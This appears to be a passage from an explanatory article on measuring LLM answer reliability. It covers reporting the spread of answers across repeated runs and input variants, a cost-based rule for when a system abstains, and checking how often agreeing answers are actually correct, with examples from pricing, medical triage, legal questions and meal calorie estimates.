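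Feng and colleagues conclude that the models tend towards rational, profit-maximizing behavior. But the best reserve price in theory is 42 or 63, depending on the distribution of bids, and the models' averages are well below both. People's average was closer, but they probably earned less because some set extreme prices and lost sales. The models' prices varied little, which helped them here even though their typical price was too low.

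### Reporting a spread and abstaining

A single answer doesn't show how weak the evidence behind it is. A sounder procedure would be to run the model several times on each of several versions of the input that differ only in irrelevant features, such as layout or document order, and report the distribution of answers.

Suppose a program sends a model five versions of a patient's message, four times each, and 15 of the 20 replies recommend seeing a doctor. If three of the four replies to every version recommend a visit, the model is uncertain. If none of the four replies to the lower-case version do, but 15 of the 16 replies to the other versions do, the lower case is affecting the decision and should be investigated. The overall share is 75% in both cases, so the report should also give the figures for each version. Even 20 runs give only a rough estimate. If 16 agree, the model's true rate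 could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

When the spread is wide, the system should be able to abstain. If a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above

$$1 - c$$

With $c = 0.2$, the system should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. When one mistake is much worse than the other, a cautious default may be better than abstaining. For example, sending a patient to a doctor unnecessarily usually does less harm than telling her to stay at home when she needs care.

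The share of runs that agree is not the probability of being right, though. A system that abstained only when runs disagreed would still have accepted Claude's answers to 89% of the legal questions and all 510 of its estimates for the sandwich. Developers therefore need to check how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct, using similar cases with known outcomes. If unanimous answers are right only 53% of the time, the system should abstain on those too.

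Wang and colleagues recommend combining several photographs and several estimates per photograph, but warn that this takes time and money and burdens the user. Averaging also can't add information that the photographs lack. A system that abstains on a meal could instead ask for that information, such as the weight of the bread or the figure on its packaging.
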